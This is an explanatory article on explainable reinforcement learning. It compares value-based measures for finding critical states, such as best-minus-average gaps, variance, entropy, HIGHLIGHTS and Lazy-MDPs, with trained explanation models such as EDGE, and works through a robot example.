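# How Explainable Reinforcement Learning Identifies Critical States: Trained Explanation Models and Value-Based Measures

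## What is a critical state, and how do the two families of methods differ?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. It has produced strong players of Go, Atari games and StarCraft II, and researchers also apply it to robots, communication networks and finance. In most recent systems a neural network makes the decisions, and even its developers cannot tell from the network's parameters why it made a particular one. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make such agents understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers in the field. Some researchers look for critical states, the few moments in an episode when the agent's choice of action strongly affects the result.

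### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent observes a state sₜ, such as the current screen of a video game, and picks an action aₜ. It then receives a reward rₜ, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent chooses actions according to its policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The target agent is the one whose behaviour someone wants to explain.

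The return is the total reward from some step onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; at γ = 1 they count in full. Chance can enter through the environment and through the policy, so the theory works with expected returns. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, and most other surveys use three quantities, which differ between texts only in notation:

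- State value: V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], the return the agent can expect from state s onward.
- Action value: Q(s,a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a], the return it can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards.
- Advantage: A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), how much better or worse action a is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state.

The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action: V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a). All three quantities depend on the policy as well as the environment. One agent may recover from a wrong turn that would cause another to fail, so the same state can have different action values for the two agents.

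Agents also differ in which of these numbers they compute. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) estimates Q for every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. An agent trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, has a network that outputs the action probabilities and usually a second network that estimates V. Both kinds of agent learn these estimates from experience, and the estimates can be wrong.

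An example shows the difference between V and Q. A robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. It has three actions in every state, and under its policy it always takes the first. Its route passes through three kinds of state.

| State | Q, action 1 | Q, action 2 | Q, action 3 | V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Junction | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
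| Beside a ledge | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the corridor, every move brings the robot nearer to the goal. At the junction, the first passage leads to the goal, and the other two lead to dead ends that the robot cannot leave. Beside the ledge, two actions keep the robot on the path and the third sends it over the edge. Because the robot always takes action 1, its state value equals the action value of action 1. This value is 10 in all three places, even though the choice of action matters only at the junction and the ledge.

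The advantages reflect this. They are (0, 0, 0) in the corridor, (0, −10, −10) at the junction and (0, 0, −10) beside the ledge. The action the robot takes has an advantage of zero in all three places, so only the actions it does not take distinguish them. Any method for finding critical states must therefore get information about those untaken actions, whether from stored estimates, from recordings in which the agent happened to behave differently, or by making it behave differently.

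### Which step, as opposed to which pixel

Much research in explainable reinforcement learning aims instead to identify which parts of an observation led the agent to choose its action in a given state. The result is usually a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image the agent sees. In one well-known method, Greydanus and colleagues blurred small patches of an Atari screen and measured how much the agent's policy and value estimate changed. The salient patches are those that caused the largest changes when blurred.

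*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls such methods observation-action explanations and contrasts them with state-reward explanations, which look for the time steps that most influence the agent's final reward. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) makes the same distinction between feature-level and state-level methods. It also has a level for methods that trace behaviour to particular training data and another for policies simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees.

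The game of Pong shows why the two questions need separate answers. Just after the agent has sent the ball towards its opponent, it has a few steps in which it can move its paddle anywhere without consequence. When the ball is about to reach its own side, a random move will probably lose the point. Cheng, Wu and colleagues use these two moments to explain what a critical step is. A saliency map might highlight the ball in both, so it would not show that the agent's decision mattered only in the second. Equally, knowing that step 412 decided the game does not explain what on the screen made the agent move up at that step.

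### Three meanings of "critical"

Several papers define a critical state in nearly the same way. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define it as a state where the choice of action has a large impact on the reward accumulated over the episode. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, describe states where the choice of action dramatically changes the prospects of success and failure. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, instead call a state critical if the policy greatly prefers a small set of actions over all the others. A strong preference often coincides with a large consequence, but it doesn't have to.

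Other work uses the term quite differently. Saulières found eight works that summarise a policy by its critical states and noted that their definitions vary. In some, the states are landmarks that the agent must pass on its way to the goal. In others, they are the states that had the most effect on its training, and in one, a critical state is a counterexample to a safety requirement. *Critical-State RL*, a 2026 paper on language models that call software tools over several turns, links the term to "trainable states". Tan, Yan and Yang (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, count this disagreement among the main obstacles to using critical states to improve agents, since what an improvement method does depends on which states it starts from.

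Much of the confusion comes from three ideas that the everyday word "critical" runs together, and the robot keeps them apart.

The first meaning is that the choice of action matters. The junction and the ledge are critical in this sense, and the corridor is not. The rest of the discussion uses this meaning. People can still disagree about how critical a state is, because the best action can be compared with the worst, the average or a random one, and these comparisons may rank the junction and the ledge in different orders.

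The second is that the state is valuable. All three of the robot's states are equally valuable, with V(s) = 10, so state value cannot identify the two that matter. A low value does not mark a critical state either. Once the robot has gone over the ledge, its action values are (0, 0, 0), which is as low as they can be, and no decision will change the outcome. Cheng, Wu and colleagues agree that the value function is a natural place to look, because it measures how promising a state is, but object that it does not always reflect how important the state is to the final reward. The robot example fully supports their objection to V. A value gap is different from V because it is any measure of how far apart the action values in one state are. It correctly identifies the robot's critical states when calculated from the true action values, but whether it does so from a real agent's estimates has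 to be tested.

Third, a state can be critical even if the agent acts correctly in it. On the route described, the robot passes the junction and the ledge correctly every time, yet both are critical. Had it taken action 3 at the ledge, the loss would have been the best action value minus the value of the action taken, 10 − 0 = 10. A large loss is possible only where the choice matters, so the critical states from a lost game are places to look for errors, though some or most of the agent's decisions there may have been good.

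Existing work partly accounts for this point. Huang and colleagues use the term "incorrect-action critical state" for a state in which the policy strongly prefers the wrong action. Tan and colleagues prompt a large language model to read an agent's trajectories and, at each step, say whether the state is crucial and give a corrected action if the agent needs one. Even with such a prompt, the meanings get mixed up. In one of their Pong analyses, the language model marked time step 150 as crucial because the paddle was too far to the left to reach the ball in time. If the ball was already out of reach, no action at step 150 could have saved the point, and the choice that mattered came earlier.

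### Two families of methods

Methods for finding critical states get their scores from one of two main places.

A model-free method computes importance from the target agent's existing value function or policy, without training a new model. If the robot were a DQN agent, such a method would take a difference between the three action values at the junction. HIGHLIGHTS, a 2018 algorithm that summarises an agent's behaviour in short clips, chooses which moments to show in this way. The method needs little computation, but it requires access to the agent's internal estimates and inherits any errors in them. If the agent wrongly estimates that all three passages are safe, the method will not identify the junction as critical.

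A model-based method trains a separate explanation model to score how much each step of a trajectory matters. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) uses one network to predict an episode's return from video and a second, the critical state detector, to output a soft mask, which weights each state by its estimated importance. StateMask instead trains a mask network to learn at which steps a random action would do no harm. Methods of this family can work without the agent's value function. Cheng, Wu and colleagues assume only that they can see what the agent observes and query its policy for actions. However, these methods require training an additional network, which Tan and colleagues describe as resource-intensive on complex tasks and as another source of uncertainty.

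In reinforcement learning, "model-based" and "model-free" normally describe how an agent learns, whereas here they describe how it is explained. In the usual sense, the model is the environment's transition probabilities and reward function. A model-based agent uses these to work out its policy, while a model-free agent, according to *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), neither knows them nor explicitly learns them. An explanation method can still use a model to explain a model-free agent. The same paper does this with a structural causal model, a set of functions for how the variables in the state affect one another. Similarly, a mask network trained to explain a PPO agent belongs to the model-based family of explanation methods, even though PPO, like DQN, is a model-free learning algorithm and neither the mask network nor the agent's network plans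 with a model of the environment. Surveys also call some explanation methods "model-agnostic", where the "model" is the target agent's own policy, which the method treats as a black box.

The division into these two families is this reference's own. None of the surveys and method papers cited here sorts critical-state methods under these names, but some draw similar distinctions. In reviewing earlier work, Cheng, Wu and colleagues contrast methods that select steps by the value function with EDGE, a 2021 method that fits an explanation model to a collection of trajectories. Saulières, writing about the important elements of a single sequence, separates methods that first learn a model from methods that use the environment's functions. The second group differs from the model-free family, which uses the agent's functions instead.

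### How the surveys divide the field

There is no standard classification of explainable reinforcement learning methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) sorts them by the part of the agent they explain: single actions, the learning process and decision problem, or long-term behaviour. Qing and colleagues criticise those categories as overlapping and propose four of their own: agent model, reward, state and task. Saulières classifies methods first by what they explain (a policy, a sequence or an action) and then by how they explain it.

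| Survey | Methods that use value gaps | Trained explanation models |
|---|---|---|
| Milani and colleagues | Long-term behaviour, under summaries | Learning process and decision problem, under reward decomposition (EDGE) |
| Saulières | Policy level, under policy summaries | Sequence level, under important elements |
| Cheng, Yu and Xing | HIGHLIGHTS and the method of Huang and colleagues do not appear | State level, in two groups |

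The separation in the first two surveys is useful to readers who want to know what an explanation is for. HIGHLIGHTS is meant to give an observer a general picture of an agent, while EDGE can explain why the agent lost a particular game. But the separation also puts methods that all score each state's importance in different chapters, and nobody compares the scores.

Cheng, Yu and Xing divide their state-level methods by the data they need. One group works from recorded trajectories. It contains EDGE and the video-based detector described above, as well as AIRS, which uses a neural network to estimate how much each state of a given trajectory contributed to the final reward. The other group, StateMask and LazyMDP, learns through live interaction with the environment. LazyMDP adds a "lazy" action to the agent's options and learns when to use it. This division splits the model-based family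 and omits the model-free one.

Grouping methods by whether they use recordings or live access captures a difference that the division by family misses. Suppose that the only data are recordings of the robot, which always takes action 1 and always arrives. No recording contains a dead end or a fall. Every episode returns 10, so the outcomes don't distinguish the junction from the corridor, however good the explanation model is. A method with live access can make the robot try the other passages and record the results. Cheng, Yu and Xing write that the fidelity of methods that use recordings depends heavily on the quality of the recorded trajectories, which limits what these methods can show about states that the recordings do not contain.

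Some methods fall outside both families. LazyMDP is a borderline case because it changes the decision problem that the agent learns to solve, rather than only explaining an agent that is already trained. The language-model approach of Tan and colleagues describes the trajectory in words and relies on the language model's prior knowledge of games and physical movement, without training an explanation model or using the agent's value function.

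## How can importance be read from a value function or a policy?

A model-free method has to reduce a state's action values to a single score, and researchers have done this in several ways. With exact action values, every version scores the corridor zero, but the versions differ in how critical they rate the ledge.

### Best minus worst

The simplest measure is the difference between the highest and the lowest action value in a state:

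I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used I(s) to ration advice. In their experiments, a trained agent, the teacher, watches a second agent learn the same task and can tell it the right action only a fixed number of times. One of their strategies, importance advising, gives advice only when I(s) reaches a threshold. They reasoned that a single move can win or lose a game at some moments, while any move will do at others. The teacher's I(s) peaked periodically over a typical game of Pac-Man. It also rose and fell in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car rocks back and forth until it can climb a hill, although no single move wins or loses that task.

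Torrey and Taylor credit the formula to Clouse, who used it to approximate how confident a learner was. Clouse applied the subtraction to the student's unfinished estimates, while Torrey and Taylor applied it to the teacher's finished ones. They argue that only the second use gives a good indication of how important the state is. Most later work applies the formula to the target agent's own estimates, regardless of how good they are.

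### HIGHLIGHTS: from scores to a summary

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, took over this formula to show people how an agent behaves. They compare the result to the videos that sports scouts make of a player's best moments, except that the clips should include failures as well as successes. The algorithm works as follows, with the settings they used for Pac-Man:

1. The program runs the agent in simulation for 50 games and keeps the latest 40 states and actions in memory.
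2. At every step it computes I(s) from the agent's action values.
3. It holds the summary in a priority queue, a list sorted by importance, with room for five entries. A new state enters if there is a free place or if it scores higher than the least important entry, which it then replaces.
4. Ten steps after a state enters, the program saves the contents of its memory as the clip for that state. The clip therefore shows 29 steps of lead-up, the state itself and 10 steps of aftermath.
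5. For 50 steps after a state enters, no other state can enter, so that clips do not overlap.

The surrounding steps provide context because a single frame means little to a viewer. Amir and Amir note that watching a self-driving car for one second reveals little about how it drives.

The program selects states as they occur, which saves memory and would allow it to run while the agent is still learning, but it can miss a peak in importance. Suppose the lowest score in the queue is 90, and Pac-Man runs towards a ghost so that the importance climbs steadily from 80 to 400 over 20 steps. The first state above 90 enters the queue, the 50-step pause begins, and the clip ends about halfway to the most dangerous moment. This matters less as the games go on, because the queue fills up with high scores and only states near a peak can still get in. Amir and Amir note that the algorithm would also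 work offline, on stored games, where a program could look for the peaks first.

HIGHLIGHTS summaries can also be repetitive. If the five highest scores all come from close encounters with ghosts, the viewer sees nearly the same clip five times. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV changes the comparison in step 3. It finds the entry most similar to the new state, for example by the Euclidean distance between feature vectors, and replaces that entry only if the new state scores higher. New ghost encounters then mainly replace other ghost encounters, so a less important but different situation can stay in the summary. The summary is no longer a list of the highest-scoring states, which is reasonable for informing a viewer but makes it a poor way to rank steps. User studies, discussed later, found that both versions helped people pick the better of two agents.

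Amir and Amir also point out a flaw in the formula. When many actions are available, the lowest action value may belong to an action the agent would never consider. For example, a car on an empty motorway can always swerve into the barrier, so the difference between the best and worst action values is large throughout an uneventful drive, and the score no longer separates routine moments from emergencies.

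### Best minus average

Huang and colleagues, in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one instead. They call a state critical if acting randomly there would produce a much worse result than acting optimally:

maxₐ Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s,a) > t

Here |A| is the number of available actions and t is a threshold. In the driving simulator, the steering range is divided into 200 actions. If only a few of them lead into the barrier, they hardly lower the average, and the empty motorway correctly gets a low score.

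For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action and whose action values are exact, this measure has a concrete meaning. Such a greedy agent has V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a). Now suppose that someone overrides one of its decisions with an action drawn uniformly at random and then lets it carry on as usual. The expected return after the override is the plain average of the action values. The expected loss is

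V(s) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s,a) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s,a)

which is best minus average. Beside the ledge, one random action in three sends the robot over the edge and costs it 10, an expected loss of 3.3. At the junction two in three do, and the expected loss is 6.7.

The equality fails if the agent is not greedy. If the robot stepped off the ledge itself one time in ten, its state value there would be 9, and a random action would reduce its return by only 9 − 6.7 = 2.3 on average, while the formula would still give 3.3. The link is still useful because anyone with a simulator can check the score by making random moves and recording the returns. It is also the score's closest connection to mask networks, which work by substituting random actions.

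### Variance

The third value-based measure comes from Karino and colleagues, who wanted to speed up learning by making an agent explore less in critical states. They start from the return itself, which is uncertain in any state because chance and the choice of action both affect it. A state is important, on their definition, if fixing the action removes much of that uncertainty:

SI(s) = Var[G | s] − Eₐ[Var[G | s, a]]

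The first term is the total variance of the return G from state s. The second is the variance that remains, on average, once the action is known. A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits the first term into the second plus the variance between the actions' expected returns. The second term cancels, which leaves

SI(s) = Varₐ[Q(s,a)]

so nobody has to estimate the full distribution of returns. The variance depends on how often each action occurs, and Karino and colleagues weight all actions equally. With the robot's own policy as the weighting the measure would be useless, since an agent that always takes action 1 produces no variation at all.

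The score was first tested in a maze of 121 cells with a column of cliffs down the middle and a single gap. After training, the score was highest in the gap. In the Atari game Breakout, it was high when the paddle had to move to avoid losing the ball, and low in a frame where the paddle was already in position to return the approaching ball. For a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, the variance was approximated from 1,000 randomly sampled actions.

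### Why the measures disagree about the ledge

The robot's action values are (10, 10, 10) in the corridor, (10, 0, 0) at the junction and (10, 10, 0) beside the ledge. The table also includes the action gap, the difference between the best and second-best action values, which some researchers use to measure importance.

| Measure | Corridor | Junction | Ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 0 | 10 | 10 |
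| Best minus average | 0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Variance | 0 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Best minus second best | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A mistake can reduce the return by 10 in both places, but two of the actions are mistakes at the junction and only one is beside the ledge. Best minus average rises with the number of mistakes, while best minus worst does not change. The action gap is zero whenever two actions tie for best, however bad the third is.

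Variance also gives a tie. Suppose that a share p of the actions in a state lead to a loss of D and the rest lead to no loss. Best minus worst is then D, best minus average is pD, and the variance is p(1 − p)D². The variance is the same for p = 1/3 and p = 2/3, because two high values and one low value are just as spread out as one high value and two low ones. It is largest when half the actions are bad and shrinks as that share rises further. With ten actions and a possible loss of 10, a state with five fatal actions has a variance of 25, while a state with nine has a variance of only 9, even though the agent must find the one safe action there.

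This is a drawback of variance when there are many actions, although it would not show in a game like Breakout, which has only a few. Best minus average seems better for finding the moments when an agent's skill decided the result. A safety inspector may prefer best minus worst because they are looking for states where even one action would be catastrophic, such as beside a ledge.

### Reading the policy instead

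The other definition from Huang and colleagues, a strong preference for a few actions, needs no action values. They measure the preference by the entropy of the policy, which is higher the more evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

A policy's entropy in a state is zero if the agent always picks the same action there and highest if it picks all actions equally often. A state counts as critical if this entropy is below a threshold. This definition can be used when the agent's value estimates are unavailable, and it also applies to continuous actions.

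The entropy definition fails on the robot. Because the robot always takes action 1, its entropy is zero in the corridor, at the junction and beside the ledge, so every state counts as critical. If it chose at random among equally good actions, the entropies would be 1.10, 0 and 0.69 (using natural logarithms), which would rank the states in the same order of importance as best minus average. The definition therefore works only for agents that act randomly when the choice doesn't matter, and ordinary training doesn't encourage this. Huang and colleagues note that maximising reward alone can produce essentially deterministic policies.

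They worked around this by training with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. The bonus encourages the agent to act randomly where this loses little reward, so its remaining preferences help show where the choice of action matters. Even then, they found action values more reliable, because the policy may earn the entropy bonus through quirks of the environment, such as clipping. If a simulator treats every steering command beyond the limit as the maximum turn, a policy can spread its commands widely beyond the limit and have high entropy while the car turns the same way each time.

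### Agents that learn V but not Q

All the value-gap formulas need Q(s,a) for every action, and many agents, such as those trained with PPO, usually learn only V(s). Huang and colleagues suggest filling the hole with one-step rollouts. For each action in turn, a program puts the simulator into state s, takes the action, notes the reward r and the next state s′, and computes

Q(s,a) ≈ r + γV(s′)

If the environment is random, the method repeats this and averages the results. It needs a simulator that can return to any chosen state, and it must simulate at least one step per action for every state on the trajectory. With 200 steering angles and an episode of 1,000 steps, that is at least 200,000 simulated steps. A robot in a real building would have to walk back to the junction to try the other passages.

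In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024) applied the best-minus-average formula to the policy network's logits instead of action values. Logits are the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. The study's PPO agents represent countries or regions that choose each year whether to carry on as before, slow their economic growth, shift to renewable energy, or combine the last two. Like Huang and colleagues, the researchers added an entropy term during training to keep the policy from becoming near-deterministic.

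The formula looks the same, but a difference between action values is an amount of return, while a difference between logits shows how strongly the agent prefers one action. It does not show how much return the agent would lose by choosing another. In one experiment, two cooperating agents had the same reward function. Towards the end of the simulation, one had a large logit difference and the other a much smaller one, even though the second also kept choosing the same action. Rudd-Jones and colleagues conclude that readers need to see the actions alongside the scores. They do not call the scores a measure of uncertainty because the method does not quantify uncertainty exactly.

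### Where to draw the line

Turning scores into a list of critical states requires a cut-off. With best minus average, a cut-off of 5 includes only the junction, while a cut-off of 3 also includes the ledge. The right cut-off also depends on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the agent's best behaviour stays the same, but every value gap becomes ten times as large and every variance a hundred times as large.

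To avoid this, Karino and colleagues set the threshold so that the top 10% of states count as critical. In Breakout, where they could not score all states, they recalculated the threshold every 1,000 steps from the 1,000 most recent states. They report that shares between 5% and 50% made no significant difference to how fast the agent learned, but a person reading an explanation would have ten times as many states to look through at 50% as at 5%. Huang and colleagues also took the top 10%, from 10,000 recorded time steps, then grouped these states into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. HIGHLIGHTS fixes the number of clips at five.

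Labelling a fixed share or number of states as critical works for any scale of reward, but it labels states as critical even when none are. With a 10% share, an agent that walks down a featureless corridor for 1,000 steps will still get 100 critical states, determined by small errors in its estimates. Rudd-Jones and colleagues call the threshold arbitrary and instead plot the full range of scores over 1,000 trajectories, though they mention 0.5 as a possible cut-off. Where there is room for it, such a plot is less misleading than a cut-off.

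### The agent's own mistakes

So far the robot's action values have been exact, but a real agent has only estimates. The worst estimates are often for the actions it does not take, and every value gap depends on them. Once an agent has settled on the first passage, it rarely sees where the other two lead, so it rarely corrects its estimates for them.

A single wrong estimate can change which state ranks as most important. Suppose the robot wrongly estimates that action 3 in the corridor is worth −5, so that its estimates there are (10, 10, −5). Best minus worst in the corridor becomes 15 and the variance becomes 50, so the harmless corridor now ranks first on both measures. Best minus average becomes 5, which is still below the junction's 6.7 but above the ledge's 3.3. This measure is less affected because it averages the bad estimate with the others, whereas best minus worst uses it directly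 as the minimum and the variance squares its distance from the mean.

The opposite error is harder to spot, because a danger the agent has never learned about does not appear in the list. Amir and Amir warn that low-quality agents may not recognise the states that people would consider important. They wanted to explore importance scores that do not rest on one agent's judgement alone, for example by combining several agents' scores. Having a better agent do the scoring, as Torrey and Taylor do, would also help. But action values depend on the policy, so the better agent's scores may not fit the target agent.

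Huang and colleagues want people to look at the agent's own critical states to find such gaps. If a self-driving car does not treat a red light as critical, a person who notices this learns not to trust the car at red lights. This is a good use of the scores, but the list is then evidence of how the agent evaluates the task, and a person has to know which states are actually critical. The person must also notice what is missing from a list of ten examples, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is a considerable burden.

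Some limits would remain even with better estimates. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, examines a related score, the difference in action value between the actions that two policies would take in a state. Lee objects that this score covers only a one-step change in behaviour and ignores how likely the agent is to reach the state. Lee's alternative measures how much the value at the start of the episode drops if the agent switches permanently to the second policy when it reaches a given state. In a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, the one-step difference was largest in the cell beside the lava, while the alternative measure was largest in a cell next to the start.

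The first of these objections applies to all the measures above. On a wide path, one step towards the edge does no harm because the agent can step back, so the step's value gap is zero. Three such steps in a row may be fatal, but only the last would get a high score.

### Adding closeness to the goal

The measures so far score single states. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, set out to rank whole trajectories. They multiply best minus worst by a second term, R(s,a), and average the product over all the steps of a trajectory τ:

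I(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ [maxₐ′ Q(s,a′) − minₐ′ Q(s,a′)] × R(s,a)

The second term is meant to capture how committed the agent is to reaching its goal. One version used the entropy of the policy, another used the error in the agent's value estimate, and a third used how many standard deviations the chosen action's value was from the average in that state. The preferred version divides the state's value by the final state's value, |V(s)/V(s_final)|, as a stand-in for closeness to the goal.

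They tested these on trajectories collected throughout the training of PPO agents, which included both good and bad attempts. To get action values, they divided continuous states into discrete ones and filled a table from the trained agent's value network. They then compared the five highest-ranked trajectories under each version. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the top five under the preferred version had an average reward of 207 and a length of 319 steps. The top five under plain best minus worst had an average reward of 117, and all reached the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, the difference was negligible, at 68.8 steps against 70.0.

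They also took the top trajectory, forced a different action at each of its states in turn, and let the agent continue from there. Every alternative took longer than the original in Acrobot and earned less reward in LunarLander. For the trajectory chosen by the plain best-minus-worst measure, some alternatives were better than the original.

These results do not show that the new term measures importance better, because the test scores a ranking on how well it finds successful trajectories, and multiplying by a state value favours those trajectories more or less directly. The results also depend heavily on how the term is calculated. When Clifford and colleagues rescaled the same state value by its highest and lowest values instead, the average reward in LunarLander fell to 121, barely above plain best minus worst. The version based on standard deviations, which contains no measure of closeness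 to the goal, reached 188.

The extra state-value term can mislead a search for critical steps, because multiplying by it lowers the score of a decisive moment early in an episode if the agent's prospects still look poor. Averaging also hides critical steps. A junction that adds 1 to the average over a 10-step trajectory adds only 0.1 over a 100-step trajectory. Clifford and colleagues found the method less informative for fully trained agents, whose trajectories are nearly identical in quality. For such agents, they propose returning to the few critical states within a single trajectory.

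### Lazy-MDPs, between the two families

Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, build the question of importance into the task. The lazy action that they add hands the decision to a fixed default policy, and every other action costs a penalty η. An agent that learns in this altered task has to work out when choosing for itself is worth the price. Jacq and colleagues prove that the best strategy depends on a quantity they call the lazy gap:

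G(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − E[Q(s,a)], with a drawn from the default policy

The agent should take control where G(s) is greater than η and be lazy everywhere else. The threshold η is the penalty for making a decision, a meaning that thresholds lack in the other methods. Somebody still has to choose η, but its useful range has derived limits. Below the minimum the agent always takes control, and above the maximum it never does.

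If the default policy picks actions uniformly at random, the lazy gap has the same formula as best minus average. Their values can still differ, because the action values are now those of the new agent and include the penalties it will incur and the risks it will take later. Suppose the robot's route leads through the junction, past the ledge, and then to the goal.

- With η = 2, the robot takes control in both places. Reaching the ledge is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the gap at the junction is 8 − 8/3 = 5.3, less than the 6.7 of the original robot.
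- With η = 4, the ledge's gap of 3.3 no longer justifies the price. The robot leaves that step to chance and can expect only 6.7 from there on. The gap at the junction falls to 4.4, which is still enough to take control.
- With η = 5, it never takes control.

Jacq and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. As they raised the penalty, the agent took control in fewer cells, until it did so only in the passages between rooms and near the treasure. In the same grid, the action gap marked every state along the best route. Best minus worst mostly reflected closeness to the reward, probably because discounting shrinks all action values, and the gaps between them, far from the reward. They did not test best minus average on an ordinary agent, so it is unclear whether the improvement comes from the formula or from the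 retraining.

On Atari games, the method gives direct evidence that many decisions matter little. With a random default policy, an agent that took control in under 10% of steps came close to the score of a standard DQN agent in Gravitar, and one that took control in 20% of steps beat the DQN agent in Private Eye. Rewards are rare in both games and DQN explores them poorly, so its scores are a weak baseline. In Zaxxon, an agent that took control in fewer than 30% of steps reached 80% of the DQN score. In Breakout, the lazy agent took control just before the ball reached the paddle, and in Bowling, only while it was aiming.

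The method of Jacq and colleagues shares features with both families. Its score is a value gap, as in the model-free family, but computing that score requires training something new, as in the model-based family. The method trains a complete second agent, and the critical states are those where this agent improves on the default policy. They need not be the states that matter for an already trained agent that someone wants to understand. Jacq and colleagues distinguish this kind of interpretability from explanation, which would have to answer "why" questions.

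If the existing agent is made the default policy to fix this problem, the method helps find errors but no longer identifies critical states, because the new agent has an incentive to take control where the existing one is noticeably suboptimal. The robot that always takes action 1 makes no errors on its route, so with it as the default policy, the lazy gap is 10 − 10 = 0 in the corridor, at the junction and beside the ledge.

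## How does a model trained on recorded episodes flag important steps?

Value gaps depend on the agent's own estimates, which are not always available. For example, a PPO agent can act without its value network, so its developers may not release that network. Recordings of the agent's episodes are often easier to get, and several methods use only these. In each, researchers collect thousands of episodes from the target agent, note the return of each episode, and train a model to predict the return from the sequence of steps. They then identify which steps the prediction depends on and call these critical.

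A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward, can learn to tell won games from lost ones, but its parameters are as hard to interpret as the agent's, so they don't show which steps mattered. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) considered two standard remedies in *EDGE*. One is to apply a saliency method to the trained predictor, but such methods usually approximate the network and so add errors. The other is an attention layer, which weights the steps before they enter the predictor, but a step's weight may not reflect how much the predictor relies on it. EDGE therefore makes the final stage of the model, which produces the prediction, interpretable.

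### Starting from a weighted sum

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *AIRS*, describe a simple predictor that people can interpret directly, a weighted sum over the time steps:

r = θ₀·g(s₀) + θ₁·g(s₁) + … + θ_T·g(s_T) + b

Here r is the return, g compresses each state into a single number, and b is a constant. If θ₁₅₀ is large, the prediction depends heavily on step 150. Yu and colleagues list three faults with this approach. The sum ignores how one state leads to the next. The compression they consider, principal component analysis, can lose much of the information in a complex state. The weights come from all the episodes together, so they cannot show that step 150 decided one game and was irrelevant in another.

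EDGE avoids the first two faults but keeps one set of weights for all episodes. AIRS computes new weights for each episode.

### EDGE: one weight for each time step

EDGE produces its scores in four steps:

1. A recurrent network processes the state and action at each time step and outputs a vector hₜ that summarises the episode so far. A small network turns the last of these vectors into a vector e for the whole episode.
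2. A Gaussian process turns the vectors for each time step into a single number fₜ.
3. A weighted sum of these numbers predicts the return: y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise. In games that end in a win or a loss, the model has one set of weights for each result and converts the sums into probabilities.
4. The weights serve as the importance scores.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and a formula called the kernel defines what counts as similar. EDGE adds two kernels together:

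covariance = αₜ² kₜ(h, h′) + αₑ² kₑ(e, e′)

The kernel kₜ compares two steps, and kₑ compares the episodes they come from. Two steps therefore get related values of f if they resemble each other or if their episodes do. Guo and colleagues argue that episodes from the same agent have a lot in common, which a model that treats each episode separately would miss. In Pong, the episode kernel separated the episodes into a cluster of wins and a cluster of losses, but the model had learned from those same results, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

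An exact Gaussian process compares every step with every other, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of steps. The Pong training data contained 4.3 million steps (21,500 episodes of 200 steps each). EDGE instead learns a small set of representative points, 100 in Pong and 600 in two simulated-robot games, and approximates the rest from them.

The weight w₁₅₀ applies to the 150th step of every episode, whatever happens there. Fixed weights suit games with regular timing, but if the robot reaches the junction at step 20 in one episode and step 35 in another, no single weight corresponds to the junction. To explain a particular game, Guo and colleagues suggest starting from the steps with the largest weights and adding any steps that correlate strongly with them in that game. In a Pong game that the agent won, EDGE highlighted the steps at which the agent hit the ball. In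 a game that it lost, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed.

Later papers disagree about what kind of explanation EDGE gives. In their survey, Cheng, Yu and Xing call it global, meaning that it describes an agent's episodes in general. In the StateMask paper, Cheng, Wu and colleagues cite the EDGE paper for the claim that EDGE has to build an independent model for each new trajectory.

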